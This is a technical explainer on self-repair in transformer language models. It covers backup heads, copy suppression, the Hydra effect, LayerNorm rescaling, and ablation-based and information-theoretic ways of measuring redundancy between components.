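How does a backup head come to copy the name only when the primaries don't? A head gives each token in the text so far a weight, called its attention. It computes the weight by comparing a query, derived from the stream at the current position, with a key from each token's position. It then copies information mainly from the tokens with the largest weights. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined the weights through which the name-movers influence the queries of later heads.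 Their analysis suggests the following steps:

1. In the intact model, a name-mover attends to "Mary" and writes a copy of the name into the stream at the end of the sentence.
2. A backup head in a later layer computes its query from this stream. The name-mover's output makes the query match "Mary" less well, so the backup attends to the name less and copies little of it.
3. After an ablation, nothing weakens the match. The backup attends to "Mary" at its original position in the sentence and copies it to the output.

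The name in the sentence corresponds to $S$ in the two-unit example, and the name-mover's output corresponds to $X_1$. The backup receives both, and $X_1$ suppresses it.

It is less clear which part of the name-mover's output suppresses the backup head. McDougall and colleagues tested whether it is the direction in the stream that raises the logit of "Mary". They removed that direction from the change that an ablation makes to the name-movers' output, before the change reached the queries of later heads. This made little difference to how much most backup heads contributed, so those heads must respond mainly to something else that the name-movers write, which the experiment did not identify.

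Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that backup heads also copy names in the intact model on other kinds of text. When they fed the stream that the name-movers normally receive directly to the backup heads, the backups began to copy names. This suggests that a backup is an ordinary name-mover in a later layer, and that earlier heads usually copy the name first on these prompts. It would also explain why the backups contribute a little in the intact model.

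### The Hydra effect

Self-repair also occurs in larger models and on other tasks. McGrath and colleagues looked for it in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that require factual knowledge. A typical prompt names the baseball player Honus Wagner and ends with "professionally plays the sport of", which the model has to complete. They ablated each attention layer and each MLP layer in turn, at the final token position, and measured the logit of the token that the intact model had ranked highest.

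McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect, even though one would expect it to be at least as large because the loss may also disrupt later layers. The two effects were also poorly correlated except in the late layers, so a layer's contribution in the intact model was a poor guide to the damage from removing it.

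McGrath and colleagues measured the direct effect of every later layer before and after each ablation. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed more to the preferred token's logit. The other attention layers' contributions hardly changed. Several MLP layers that lowered this logit in the intact model lowered it less after the ablation. They named the increase in one attention layer's contribution after another is ablated the Hydra effect.

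They then added up the changes in all later layers for each prompt and compared the sum with the direct effect of the ablated layer. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70 percent of the logit lost directly through the ablation. It was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the lost direct effect explained 92 percent of the variance in the later layers' response. That figure measures how consistently the later layers responded across prompts, not how much of the loss they restored.

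After ablations in earlier layers, much of the compensation came from other attention layers. When layer 23 was ablated, almost all of it came from MLP layers that stopped suppressing the preferred token. The 70 percent figure includes both responses, so it overstates how much of a lost layer's job other layers take over.

### Repair of single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole attention layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are only one kind of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated single heads on a sample of the text used to train the models. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's own direct contribution. In the notation used earlier,

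$$\text{self-repair} = TE - DE.$$

In the earlier example, the direct effect is a drop of 3 but the logit falls by only 1, so the self-repair is $-1 - (-3) = 2$. In the case where the logit falls by 5, it is $-5 - (-3) = -2$. Rushing and Nanda call negative self-repair downstream breakage, because later units do worse without the head's output.

Rushing and Nanda applied this measure to Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, using resample ablation on a million tokens from its training data. For many heads, ablating the head changed the logit by less, on average, than the head's direct contribution to it. They found the same pattern in other models, including GPT-2 and Llama-7B.

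Repair was usually partial, so removing a repaired head still did some damage. It also varied greatly from token to token, so the average repair rate is a poor predictor of what will happen on any one input. Rushing and Nanda plotted results for 5,000 individual tokens in a smaller Pythia model. For heads that were repaired on average, later units restored almost nothing on some tokens. On others they restored more than the whole loss, so the ablation improved the prediction. One head's direct contributions were substantial but had no clear relationship to the damage from ablating it.

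Some repair occurred even when the ablated heads were in the last layer. In Pythia models, a layer's attention heads and MLP run in parallel on the same input, so no attention head or MLP comes after the last layer's heads. Only the final normalisation step could have restored the logit.

### Repair without a backup

Before a transformer converts the stream into logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the stream by a scaling factor. This factor is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. Let $\sigma$ be the factor in the intact model and $\sigma'$ the factor after an ablation, and let $\ell$ be the correct token's intact logit, measured relative to the average logit. For a head with no later units, Rushing and Nanda show that

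$$TE = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\ell + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,DE.$$

If the ablation makes the stream shorter, $\sigma'$ is smaller than $\sigma$, and the first term increases a logit that was already positive. Suppose that $\ell = 10$, the head contributed 0.5, and $\sigma/\sigma' = 1.02$. Then

$$TE = 0.02 \times 10 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.31.$$

The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so rescaling has restored 0.19 of it.

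The stream gets shorter because the parts of a model often write in similar directions. When a head contributes strongly to the correct token, other heads and MLP layers are probably promoting that token too. Removing the head's output therefore shortens the stream, and substituting its output from unrelated text is unlikely to restore the length, since that output rarely points the same way. Rushing and Nanda tested this for one head in Pythia-160M on the 2 percent of tokens where its direct contribution was largest. The scaling factor fell on 91 percent of these tokens with resample ablation, 99 percent with mean ablation and 100 percent with zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation shortened the stream so much that the correct logit sometimes rose, even though the head had been promoting the correct token.

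Across many layers in several models, rescaling restored roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect on the tokens where that effect was largest. Rushing and Nanda capped the share restored on each token between 0 and 100 percent because the uncapped values were too extreme to average, so the figure is only a rough guide. An average of 30 percent could mean that rescaling restores about a third of the loss on every token, or that it restores more than the whole loss on 30 percent of tokens and nothing on the rest.

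Rescaling also affects the model's choice between tokens less than it affects the correct token's logit. If the correct token has a logit of 10 and its closest rival has 8, increasing both by 2 percent raises the correct logit by 0.2 but widens the gap by only 0.04. The remaining signal becomes stronger, but no unit supplies what the lost head contributed. Rescaling also does not explain the backup heads in GPT-2. Gong and colleagues found that ablating the backups did more damage when the primaries were already gone, and about 80 percent of this increase remained when they kept the scaling factors at their intact values.

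Repair can also come from a later unit that normally cancels part of what an earlier unit writes, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. In Rushing and Nanda's example, a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later unit subtracts $0.7x$ in response, for a net contribution of $0.3x$. Ablating the head removes both terms. The direct effect is $-x$, but the total effect is only $-0.3x$, so the measured self-repair is $0.7x$.

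Rushing and Nanda traced much of this response in MLP layers to a small number of neurons. In Pythia-160M, they ablated a head just before the final MLP layer and found that, on most of the tokens they examined, the neuron in that layer that compensated most had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, a single neuron restored at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in more than 40 percent of the cases they tested. The neurons involved changed from one prompt to the next, and in Pythia-160M no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16 percent of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda also estimated that about 40 percent of the neurons in the final layer changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out, so a few neurons that lower the correct logit less are only part of the explanation.

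Attention heads can erase too. McDougall and colleagues studied L10H7 (layer 10, head 7) in GPT-2 small, which reduces the model's tendency to repeat words from the text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again. L10H7 attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. To test whether it was the head's main role, they removed everything else the head did, and 76.9 percent of its effect on the model's predictions on ordinary text remained.

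In the indirect-object task, copying gives the correct answer, so copy suppression works against it. The name-movers promote "Mary", and L10H7 and another head, L11H10, lower its logit, though not enough to change the model's answer. After the name-movers are ablated, these two heads have less to suppress, so they lower the logit less. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39 percent of the self-repair on this task to the two heads. They are easy to confuse with backup heads because both raise the logit difference after the ablation, but the suppressing heads do so by attending to "Mary" less, while the backup heads attend to it more.

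Whether a unit is erasing or taking over can depend on which unit is ablated. When L10H7 is ablated, the word it would have suppressed keeps its high logit, and L11H10 often suppresses the word instead. L11H10 is then a backup for L10H7, although it merely erases when the name-movers are active.

The table compares these mechanisms in small examples. In each example, the ablated unit adds 1 to the output when $S = 1$, and the ablation sets that unit to 0.

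| Response of the later network | Intact output | Output after ablation | Direct effect | Total effect | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Backup outputs $S - X_1$ | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Eraser outputs $-0.7X_1$ | 0.3 | 0 | −1 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| LayerNorm multiplies the rest, which is 9, by 1.05 | 10 | 9.45 | −1 | −0.55 | 0.45 |

In the eraser's row, 70 percent of the direct effect counts as repaired, yet none of the signal survives the ablation. The direct effect overestimates the ablated unit's net contribution because the eraser cancels 70 percent of it. The eraser is also observationally redundant with the unit it erases, since its output, $-0.7X_1$, determines $X_1$. But it has access to $S$ only through that unit, so it can't replace it. Only the backup makes the network causally redundant in the sense defined earlier, because it supplies the missing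 effect. A positive self-repair score therefore doesn't prove that a unit has a backup.

### Why models trained without dropout repair themselves

Dropout in the language model's own training could explain backups, since a network that often loses parts of itself would benefit from having replacements. According to McGrath and colleagues, Wang and colleagues suggested this as the reason for the backup heads in GPT-2. But Chinchilla repaired itself even though its developers had trained it without dropout or any similar technique. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, although it may still make repair stronger. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout than in GPT-2. However, those models also use separate matrices to represent input and output tokens, while GPT-2 uses one matrix for both, so the comparison doesn't isolate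 the effect of dropout.

Self-repair is puzzling in models trained without dropout, because a model in normal use never loses a layer, so protection against that loss seems to waste parameters. McGrath and colleagues conjectured, but did not test, that weight updates might occasionally break a component during training. This would act as a natural form of dropout, giving an advantage to networks that tolerate such failures.

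Some kinds of repair come from mechanisms that have another purpose. LayerNorm rescales the stream on every input, whether or not anything is missing. Copy suppression improves predictions on ordinary text by lowering the weight on words the model would otherwise repeat. McDougall and colleagues speculate that it develops because it makes the model less overconfident, or because it corrects crude copying by earlier heads. A copy suppression head subtracts less when the model predicts a word less strongly. Some repair may also be an accident of the unnatural activations that ablation creates.

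Backup heads need a different explanation, since they do supply what is missing. Rushing and Nanda favour the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the stream holds a draft of the prediction and many components reduce its remaining error. A later head has little to correct if an earlier head has already copied the name, but more if the earlier head is missing. The second unit in the opening example follows this rule exactly, since $S - X_1$ is the error that remains after $X_1$ contributes. The hypothesis also explains why training would keep the heads that back up the name-movers, since they copy names themselves on other texts.

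Rushing and Nanda found some direct evidence that heads respond to work already done. They took the output of a head in GPT-2 medium, multiplied it by three and added it to that head's input stream. The more they added, the less the head contributed to the correct token. But other heads contributed more when they received their own output, which the hypothesis does not predict. Rushing and Nanda also noted informally that later heads do not seem to replace induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, or heads that attend to the previous token. These heads may do work that later layers always depend on, or work that is too complex for several layers to duplicate. The hypothesis is plausible for heads like the name-movers, but it doesn't describe every part of a transformer.

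### Recovery from damaged inputs

Models in use encounter damaged inputs, such as misspelled words or missing numbers, and often still give the right answer. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied how they do this. They trained two small transformers on undamaged number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and then replaced some of the numbers, but never the last, with zeros or other wrong values. The larger, ten-layer model still got half of its answers right with 40 percent of the numbers replaced. Garg and Beck also tested five existing language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on questions with missing, misspelled or replaced words.

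Garg and Beck traced the recovery by patching clean activations into the damaged runs at selected positions. In the first layer of the ten-layer model, restoring a damaged position changed the correct token's logit about 20 times as much as restoring an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, the undamaged positions mattered more, and in the late layers nearly all the effect was at the final position, where the model makes its prediction. This shift from damaged to undamaged positions also occurred in the larger language models.

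This recovery may not involve any backup units. In the sequence 2, 4, 0, 8, 10, where 0 has replaced 6, the step of 2 is still clear from the other numbers, so the next number must be 12. Because the input contains the same information several times, a model that combines evidence from many positions can recover with the same heads it always uses. Garg and Beck describe recovery from damaged inputs as related to self-repair but distinct from it.

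Garg and Beck did not test whether the two share a mechanism. They made four, six or all eight heads in one layer attend equally to every token so far, and accuracy on damaged inputs stayed close to its previous level. But this is an average over layers, so it could hide one layer that matters. They also did not report whether other heads contributed more after the change, which would reveal a backup. The small models have no MLP layers, so erasing MLP neurons can't explain their recovery. These models were trained with dropout, so the results do not show whether recovery would develop without it.

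In the two-unit system, the backup can compensate for the ablation of $X_1$ but not for damage to the input. If $S$ changes from +1 to −1 before either unit receives it, $X_1$ becomes −1, $X_2$ stays at 0 and the output is wrong. The backup compares $X_1$ with the same damaged value of $S$, so it detects no error.

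## How do interventions tell duplicates, backups and bystanders apart?

Three ablation experiments can show whether two units are duplicates, a primary and its silent backup, or a used unit and a bystander. The experimenter ablates each unit alone, then both together, then one while freezing the other at its intact activation.

### Three tests on a pair of units

Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the damage from ablating each unit alone, and $D_{12}$ the damage from ablating both. In this notation, the interaction is

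$$J_{12} = D_{12} - D_1 - D_2.$$

Let $F$ be the damage from ablating $X_1$ while $X_2$ is frozen. The table gives these quantities, in percentage points of accuracy, for the silent backup and for three of the four rules that fit the same recordings. Each ablation sets the unit to 0. The silent-backup system normally outputs +1 or −1, so an output of 0 counts as a guess that is right half the time.

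| System | $X_1$ ablated | $X_2$ ablated | Both ablated | Interaction | $X_1$ ablated, $X_2$ frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 50 | +50 | 0 |
| Silent backup, $X_2 = S - X_1$ | 0 | 0 | 50 | +50 | 50 |
| AND | 50 | 50 | 50 | −50 | 50 |
| $Y = X_1$ | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Ablating $X_2$ alone does no damage whether it is a duplicate (the OR network), an idle backup (the silent-backup system) or a bystander ($Y = X_1$). Joint ablation identifies the bystander, because ablating $X_2$ after $X_1$ does no further damage under $Y = X_1$ but does 50 points of further damage in the other two systems. In the AND network, either ablation alone does all the damage, so the interaction is negative.

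Joint ablation doesn't distinguish the OR network from the silent backup, but ablating $X_1$ while freezing $X_2$ at its intact activation does. In the OR network, $X_2$ carried $S$ in the intact model, so its frozen activation still gives the right answer. The silent backup's intact activation was 0, so freezing it there prevents it from taking over when $X_1$ is ablated. Ablating $X_2$ and freezing $X_1$ harms neither system, so the asymmetry also shows which unit is the backup. The direct effect defined earlier is measured with every other unit frozen, whereas this test freezes only the suspected backup and lets the rest of the network respond.

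Real units can be partly duplicates and partly backups. Adding and subtracting $F$ splits the interaction accordingly:

$$J_{12} = (F - D_1) + (D_{12} - F - D_2).$$

The first bracket is the damage that $X_2$ prevents by changing its activation. The second is the extra value of $X_2$'s intact activation once $X_1$ is missing. For OR, the brackets are 0 and 50, and for the silent backup, they are 50 and 0.

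An eraser can look like a backup in both the joint test and the freezing test. In the earlier example, the eraser is $X_2 = -0.7X_1$, with $S = 1$ and an intact output of 0.3. Ablating $X_1$ lowers the output by 0.3, and so does ablating both units. Ablating the eraser alone raises the output by 0.7, so the interaction is $0.3 - 0.3 + 0.7 = 0.7$. With the eraser frozen at −0.7, ablating $X_1$ lowers the output by 1, which is 0.7 more than when the eraser can respond. Only ablating $X_2$ by itself distinguishes the two, because this improves the output if $X_2$ is an eraser and changes nothing if it is a silent backup.

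The interaction also depends on how one measures damage. If the output is $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$, each ablation lowers it by 0.5 when $S = 1$ and both together lower it by 1, so the interaction is zero. If the network instead returns 1 whenever this sum exceeds 0.25, neither ablation alone causes an error, and the interaction in accuracy is +50. If the cutoff is 0.75, the interaction in accuracy is −50.

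The replacement value matters as much. Setting the units to 1 instead of 0 makes the interaction −50 for OR and +50 for AND. If independent random bits replace the units, ablating both causes a loss of 50 points, the sum of the two separate losses of 25. The interaction is then zero for both networks, because averaging over replacement values cancels the positive and negative cases.

### Why testing one unit at a time misses causes

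Single ablations rely on the counterfactual theory of causation, which David Lewis formalised in 1973. On this theory, an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. Mueller uses an example from Ned Hall to show where such tests fail. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at once. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so the test identifies neither throw as a cause, although both were, just as it identifies neither unit in the overdetermined OR network.

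If Suzy's rock arrives first, it breaks the bottle. Billy's rock does nothing, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown. This is preemption, as in the silent-backup system. Mueller writes that single ablations would find the primary in such a case but not the backup. That holds if the backup makes up for only part of the loss, as in GPT-2, where ablating the name-movers still did some damage. If the backup makes up for all of it, as with the bottle, removing the primary changes nothing either, and single ablations miss both units.

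Mueller points out that partial repair makes preemption easier to investigate than overdetermination, because researchers can ablate a known unit and check which others begin to matter. With active duplicates, there may be no known unit to start from. Mueller argues against accepting a few missed causes to keep the search tractable, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and single ablations would then miss those kinds systematically.

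### Patching in both directions

Patching gives another way to find duplicates without ablating every pair. It relies on the earlier logic-gate result that damaging a unit and restoring it can have different effects. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, turned this difference into a method for classifying connections, or edges, between units. They distinguish three kinds of gate:

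- In an AND gate, the receiving unit needs all of its inputs. Damaging one input has a large effect, but restoring one does not.
- In an OR gate, any one input is enough. Restoring one input has a large effect, but damaging one does not.
- In an ADDER gate, the inputs contribute separately, so both operations have an effect.

Chen and colleagues run two searches for important edges, one that damages edges and one that restores them. Edges found only by damaging count as AND, edges found only by restoring count as OR, and edges found by both count as ADDER. Most existing methods only damage edges, so they find at most part of an OR gate. A greedy search, which removes edges one after another, discards the first OR input it tests because the other still works. It then keeps the other, so which input it keeps depends on the order of testing.

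On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues removed either one or two edges into the same receiving unit. Removing two edges changed the output about as much as removing one for AND gates, but much more for ADDER gates. Removing a single OR edge had little effect, partly because an edge whose removal had a large effect would not have counted as OR. The functions of the connected heads are more informative. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function in Wang and colleagues' account of the task, while AND gates typically joined heads with different functions.

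The labels also depend on where each search stops. If the damaging search keeps many more edges than the restoring one, some ADDER edges are classified as AND. Chen and colleagues therefore had both searches keep the same number of edges. The proportions of the three gates still varied with the search method, so they don't measure how much of GPT-2's circuit is redundant.

Patching in either direction misses a perfectly silent backup. The backup's activation is 0 in both the clean and corrupted runs, so exchanging the two changes nothing. Patching the whole primary doesn't change the output either. Suppose $S$ is −1 in the corrupted run and the experimenter restores $X_1$ to +1. The backup becomes $-1 - 1 = -2$, and the output remains −1. Patching in both directions can therefore find active duplicates, but it can't replace joint ablation.

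Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the gap between the two directions is itself an interaction, between the patched unit and everything that bypasses it. Let $Y(a, M(a'))$ be the output when the model runs on input $a$ but unit $M$ has its activation from input $a'$. With $a$ clean and $a'$ corrupted, the effects of removing and restoring the unit are

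$$\text{removal} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')), \qquad \text{restoration} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a').$$

Their difference is the interaction effect:

$$\text{INT} = \text{removal} - \text{restoration}.$$

For either unit of the OR network, with $S = 1$ in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one, the removal effect is 0 and the restoration effect is 1, so INT is −1. For the AND network, INT is +1. These signs are opposite to those of $J$ because INT is positive when the rest of the model makes the unit more effective.

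Testing a head only by removing it or only by restoring it can be misleading. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested L9H9, one of GPT-2's three name-movers, on 1,000 pairs of prompts in which the corrupted prompt has no repeated name. Restoring L9H9 raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than restoring any other head, but removing it lowered the difference by only 0.29, which ranked it twelfth. Restoration can also understate a head's importance. Heads that detect the repeated name had almost no effect when restored, because a prompt without a repeated name gives them nothing to detect and later heads nothing to combine with their output.

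The size of INT depends on the prompts as well as the network. If $\delta_M$ is the change in the unit's output between the two inputs and $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses it, then

$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,K,$$

where $K$ is the greatest curvature of the later computation between the two inputs. If later layers simply add the contributions, $K$ is zero and so is the interaction. It is also small if the prompts are nearly alike. In GPT-2 small, the rankings by removal and restoration had a correlation of 0.92 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names, but 0.51 when it contained no repeated name. In GPT-2 medium the latter figure was 0.15. A study that used only closely matched prompts would therefore find little interaction even in a circuit with known backups.

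### Redundancy and synergy defined by intervention

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, define redundancy and synergy through interventions. They measure the model's loss $L(C)$ when the inputs in a set $C$ keep their values and values drawn from reference data replace all the others. The gain from input $i$ is the fall in loss when it keeps its value too:

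$$G_i(C) = L(C) - L(C \cup \{i\}).$$

This gain depends on which other inputs are available. Let $\pi_i$ be the gain when all the others are replaced. Uniqueness $U_i$ is the smallest gain over all sets $C$, and

$$R_i = \pi_i - U_i, \qquad S_i = \max_C G_i(C) - \pi_i.$$

An input is redundant to the extent that the presence of other inputs can make it less useful, and synergistic to the extent that it can make it more useful. The next table applies these definitions to $X_1$ in the small examples, with 0 as the replacement value and the percentage of errors as the loss. The last column gives the PID redundancy between the two units.

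| System | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic | PID redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 50 | 0 | 1 bit |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1 bit |
| $Y = X_1$ | 50 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Silent backup | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 bits |

PID divides the information that the units carry jointly in the intact model, while Aghilar and colleagues divide the largest reduction in loss that one unit can provide under replacement. The two redundancies agree for OR and disagree for the other three systems. The interventional scores depend on the replacement values and on the model's output for combinations of values that the intact model may never produce. With random bits as replacements, for example, OR and AND would both score 25 points of uniqueness and no redundancy or synergy. Uniqueness can be negative if keeping the input makes predictions worse in some setting.

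The silent backup's row is calculated by letting $X_2$ respond when $X_1$ is replaced. The definitions don't need to specify this for inputs, which don't respond to one another, but attention heads do respond to one another. If $X_2$ keeps its recorded activation instead, all 50 points become unique to $X_1$ and the backup scores zero, like a bystander. Anyone who applies these scores to heads has to choose between the two versions, and comparing them amounts to the freezing test.

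Aghilar and colleagues also score pairs, using a difference with the opposite sign to $J$, so a positive value indicates synergy. They compute this difference with every combination of other inputs intact and keep the most positive and most negative values. A pair can therefore count as both redundant and synergistic, depending on which other inputs are intact. They applied the method to GPT-2's indirect-object circuit and report that it separated redundant backup heads from synergistic pairs.

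### More than two units

For larger groups, pairwise interactions are not enough. Let $D(A)$ be the damage from ablating every unit in a set $A$. Möbius inversion, a standard technique from combinatorics, assigns an interaction to every set $T$ by adding and subtracting the damages of its subsets:

$$J(T) = \sum_{A \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|A|} D(A).$$

For a single unit this is its own damage, and for two units it is the pairwise interaction. For three units it is

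$$J_{123} = D_{123} - D_{12} - D_{13} - D_{23} + D_1 + D_2 + D_3.$$

The interactions of all the subsets of a group add up exactly to the damage from ablating the whole group. Three copies of a fair bit $S$ show why the higher-order interactions matter. The table's values are again in percentage points of accuracy, with ablated units set to 0.

| Rule | One ablated | Two ablated | Three ablated | Interaction of each pair | Interaction of all three |
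|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | +50 |
| Majority vote | 0 | 50 | 50 | +50 | −100 |
| 1 if an odd number are 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 | −100 | +200 |

When three copies are combined by OR, ablating one or two of them doesn't change the output, because at least one copy survives. In general, finding $k$ duplicates of this kind requires ablating all $k$ at once.

Aghilar and colleagues prove a related result for a function of three independent fair bits that outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Replacing any one bit with a random one makes the output uninformative. Some standard pairwise scores give zero for every pair, and others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as values of +1/4 or −1/4. Their own decomposition gives each input zero uniqueness, zero redundancy and a synergy of 1/2, measured in squared error.

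Computing every interaction among $n$ units takes $2^n - 1$ ablation experiments. That is 2,047 for eleven heads, which is feasible, and more than $10^{43}$ for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Testing all pairs of those 144 heads takes 10,296 joint ablations but misses every interaction among three or more heads.

A cheaper option is to ablate a whole group $P$ and then measure how much the damage from one further unit $u$ has changed. Gong and colleagues show that this change is the sum of all the interactions that link the unit to members of the group:

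$$D(P \cup \{u\}) - D(P) - D(u) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subseteq P} J(R \cup \{u\}).$$

The sum is exact, but its terms can cancel. Under the majority vote, if $P$ contains two of the three copies, ablating them already lowers performance by 50 points. Ablating the third has no further effect, so it looks like a bystander, because its two pairwise interactions of +50 cancel the three-way interaction of −100. If $P$ contains only one copy, the same calculation gives +50. The choice of group therefore affects which backups the test can find.

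### Joint damage in trained networks

Researchers have run all three tests on the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. The table shows the drops in logit difference that Gong and colleagues measured. The "sum" column adds up the drops from ablating each head in the group on its own.

| Heads | Sum of single ablations | Joint ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primaries | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
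| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The 1.9-fold figure mentioned earlier is the damage from the joint ablation (1.30) divided by the summed damage from eleven single ablations (0.67). Random sets of the same size were roughly additive. Within each group, the joint damage was slightly less than the sum, so the excess comes from interaction between the groups. Ablating each group separately caused damage of 0.28 and 0.30, so the interaction between them is $1.30 - 0.28 - 0.30 = 0.72$.

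The freezing experiment shows how much of this comes from a change in the backups' activations. Adding the freezing loss of 0.57 reported earlier to the 0.28 from ablating the primaries gives $F = 0.85$. The split is then

$$0.72 = (0.85 - 0.28) + (1.30 - 0.85 - 0.30) = 0.57 + 0.15.$$

On these averages, about four fifths of the interaction comes from the backups' response to the ablation. The rest comes from activations that were already present and became more valuable once the primaries were ablated. This split is much closer to the silent backup case than to the OR case, but it is approximate, since the freezing figure alone has an uncertainty of about 0.09.

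Ablating the primaries also raised the direct contribution of the 133 heads outside both groups, from −0.77 to +0.39, about as large an increase as the backups showed. Some of these heads are erasers, and freezing them can lower the logit difference more than freezing backups does. When Gong and colleagues froze another set of eight heads, which repeatedly included the copy-suppressing head L10H7, the logit difference fell by 1.62. A large drop from freezing a group therefore shows that the group's response matters, but not that the group takes over the primaries' job.

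Individual backups also differ in ways the group results don't show. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts and measured each head's effect before and after removing the name-movers. L10H2 behaved as a backup should, since removing it did 0.05 damage with the name-movers in place and 0.31 without them. L11H2 went from harming the right answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. But L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, which Wang and colleagues had also classed as backups, had nearly the same effect in both conditions, and their interaction with the name-movers was at most 0.02 in size. They are backups in the sense that they copy names, but in this test they didn't make up for the missing name-movers.

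L10H7 showed the pattern of an eraser instead. Removing it raised the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model, but lowered the difference by 0.27 after the name-movers had been removed.

Interactions can be strong enough that ablating more heads does less damage. In the same experiments, removing the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit pushed towards the right answer when the circuit was intact and towards the wrong one when it was missing. The joint damage is smaller than the sum of the separate damages, so this interaction is negative, like that of AND. Negative interactions also arise when one head depends on another's output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found one in all 36 pairs of a head that detects or tracks repeated names and a later head that uses the result.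 A negative interaction can therefore come from a chain of heads as well as from two inputs that a later unit needs together.

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) reports an extreme case of components that matter far more together than alone. It compared ablation with gradient attribution, which estimates a component's importance from how steeply the output changes with its activation, in small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.72 on reversing a sequence but only 0.27 on sorting. Gradients gave high scores to early-layer components that could be ablated one at a time with little damage. Ye calls these components Gradient Bloats, and ablating them together did 14 times the damage that the single ablations predicted.

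A ratio of 14 doesn't make this redundancy seven times as strong as GPT-2's 1.9, because the ratio grows without limit as the single effects approach zero. For the OR network it is infinite, although the joint damage is only 50 points. The interaction, which is the difference between joint and summed damage, doesn't have this problem. Ye treats the high gradient scores as errors because the components have little effect alone. But the joint result suggests that the single ablations were misleading too, since they underestimated what the components contribute as a group.

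## How much ablation damage can information measures predict?

Recording the intact model takes far less compute than testing every joint ablation. Gutknecht and colleagues proved that such recordings give a lower bound on the damage from a single ablation, provided that the other units do not respond to it. The actual damage can be far greater than this bound, because later layers have fixed weights and may use the remaining information poorly.

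### The information that only one unit carries

Let $X_1, \ldots, X_n$ be the units of a layer, $\mathbf{X}$ all of them together, and $\mathbf{X}_{-j}$ all of them except $X_j$. The target $Y$ is what the network should predict, such as the digit in an image. The vulnerability of unit $j$ is

$$v_j = \frac{I(X_j;Y \mid \mathbf{X}_{-j})}{I(\mathbf{X};Y)}.$$

The numerator is the information about $Y$ that $X_j$ adds to what all the other units provide, and the denominator is the total information that all the units provide about $Y$. If two units both copy a fair bit $Y$, neither adds information to the other, so both vulnerabilities are 0. If only $X_1$ carries $Y$, then $v_1 = 1$. If $Y$ is the exclusive-or of two units and neither unit alone is informative about $Y$, both vulnerabilities are 1. For two units, the numerator equals the unique plus the synergistic information, $U_j + S$.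 This sum can be computed from entropies alone, so an analyst doesn't have to choose between the competing measures of redundancy.

Suppose an experimenter ablates $X_j$ by replacing it with a value $\xi$ that is independent of the units and the target. Zero, the mean and a random resample all meet this condition. Activation patching often doesn't, because the replacement comes from an input chosen to resemble the current one. Gutknecht and colleagues' proof has three steps.

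1. The later layers now receive $\mathbf{X}_{-j}$ and $\xi$. Since $\xi$ is unrelated to everything else, it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about $Y$, which is therefore $H(Y \mid \mathbf{X}_{-j})$.
2. The chain rule splits the total information into what the other units carry and what $X_j$ adds:

$$I(\mathbf{X};Y) = I(\mathbf{X}_{-j};Y) + I(X_j;Y \mid \mathbf{X}_{-j}).$$

By definition, the last term is $v_j\,I(\mathbf{X};Y)$, so the other units carry $I(\mathbf{X};Y) - v_j\,I(\mathbf{X};Y)$.

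3. Subtracting this amount from $H(Y)$ gives the uncertainty after the ablation:

$$H(Y \mid \mathbf{X}_{-j}) = H(Y \mid \mathbf{X}) + v_j\,I(\mathbf{X};Y).$$

Ablating unit $j$ therefore raises the remaining uncertainty about $Y$ by exactly $v_j\,I(\mathbf{X};Y)$ bits, whichever of the three replacements the experimenter uses. Later processing can't reverse this, because no calculation on the other units can produce information they don't contain. For example, LayerNorm's rescaling can restore part of a lost logit but none of the lost information.

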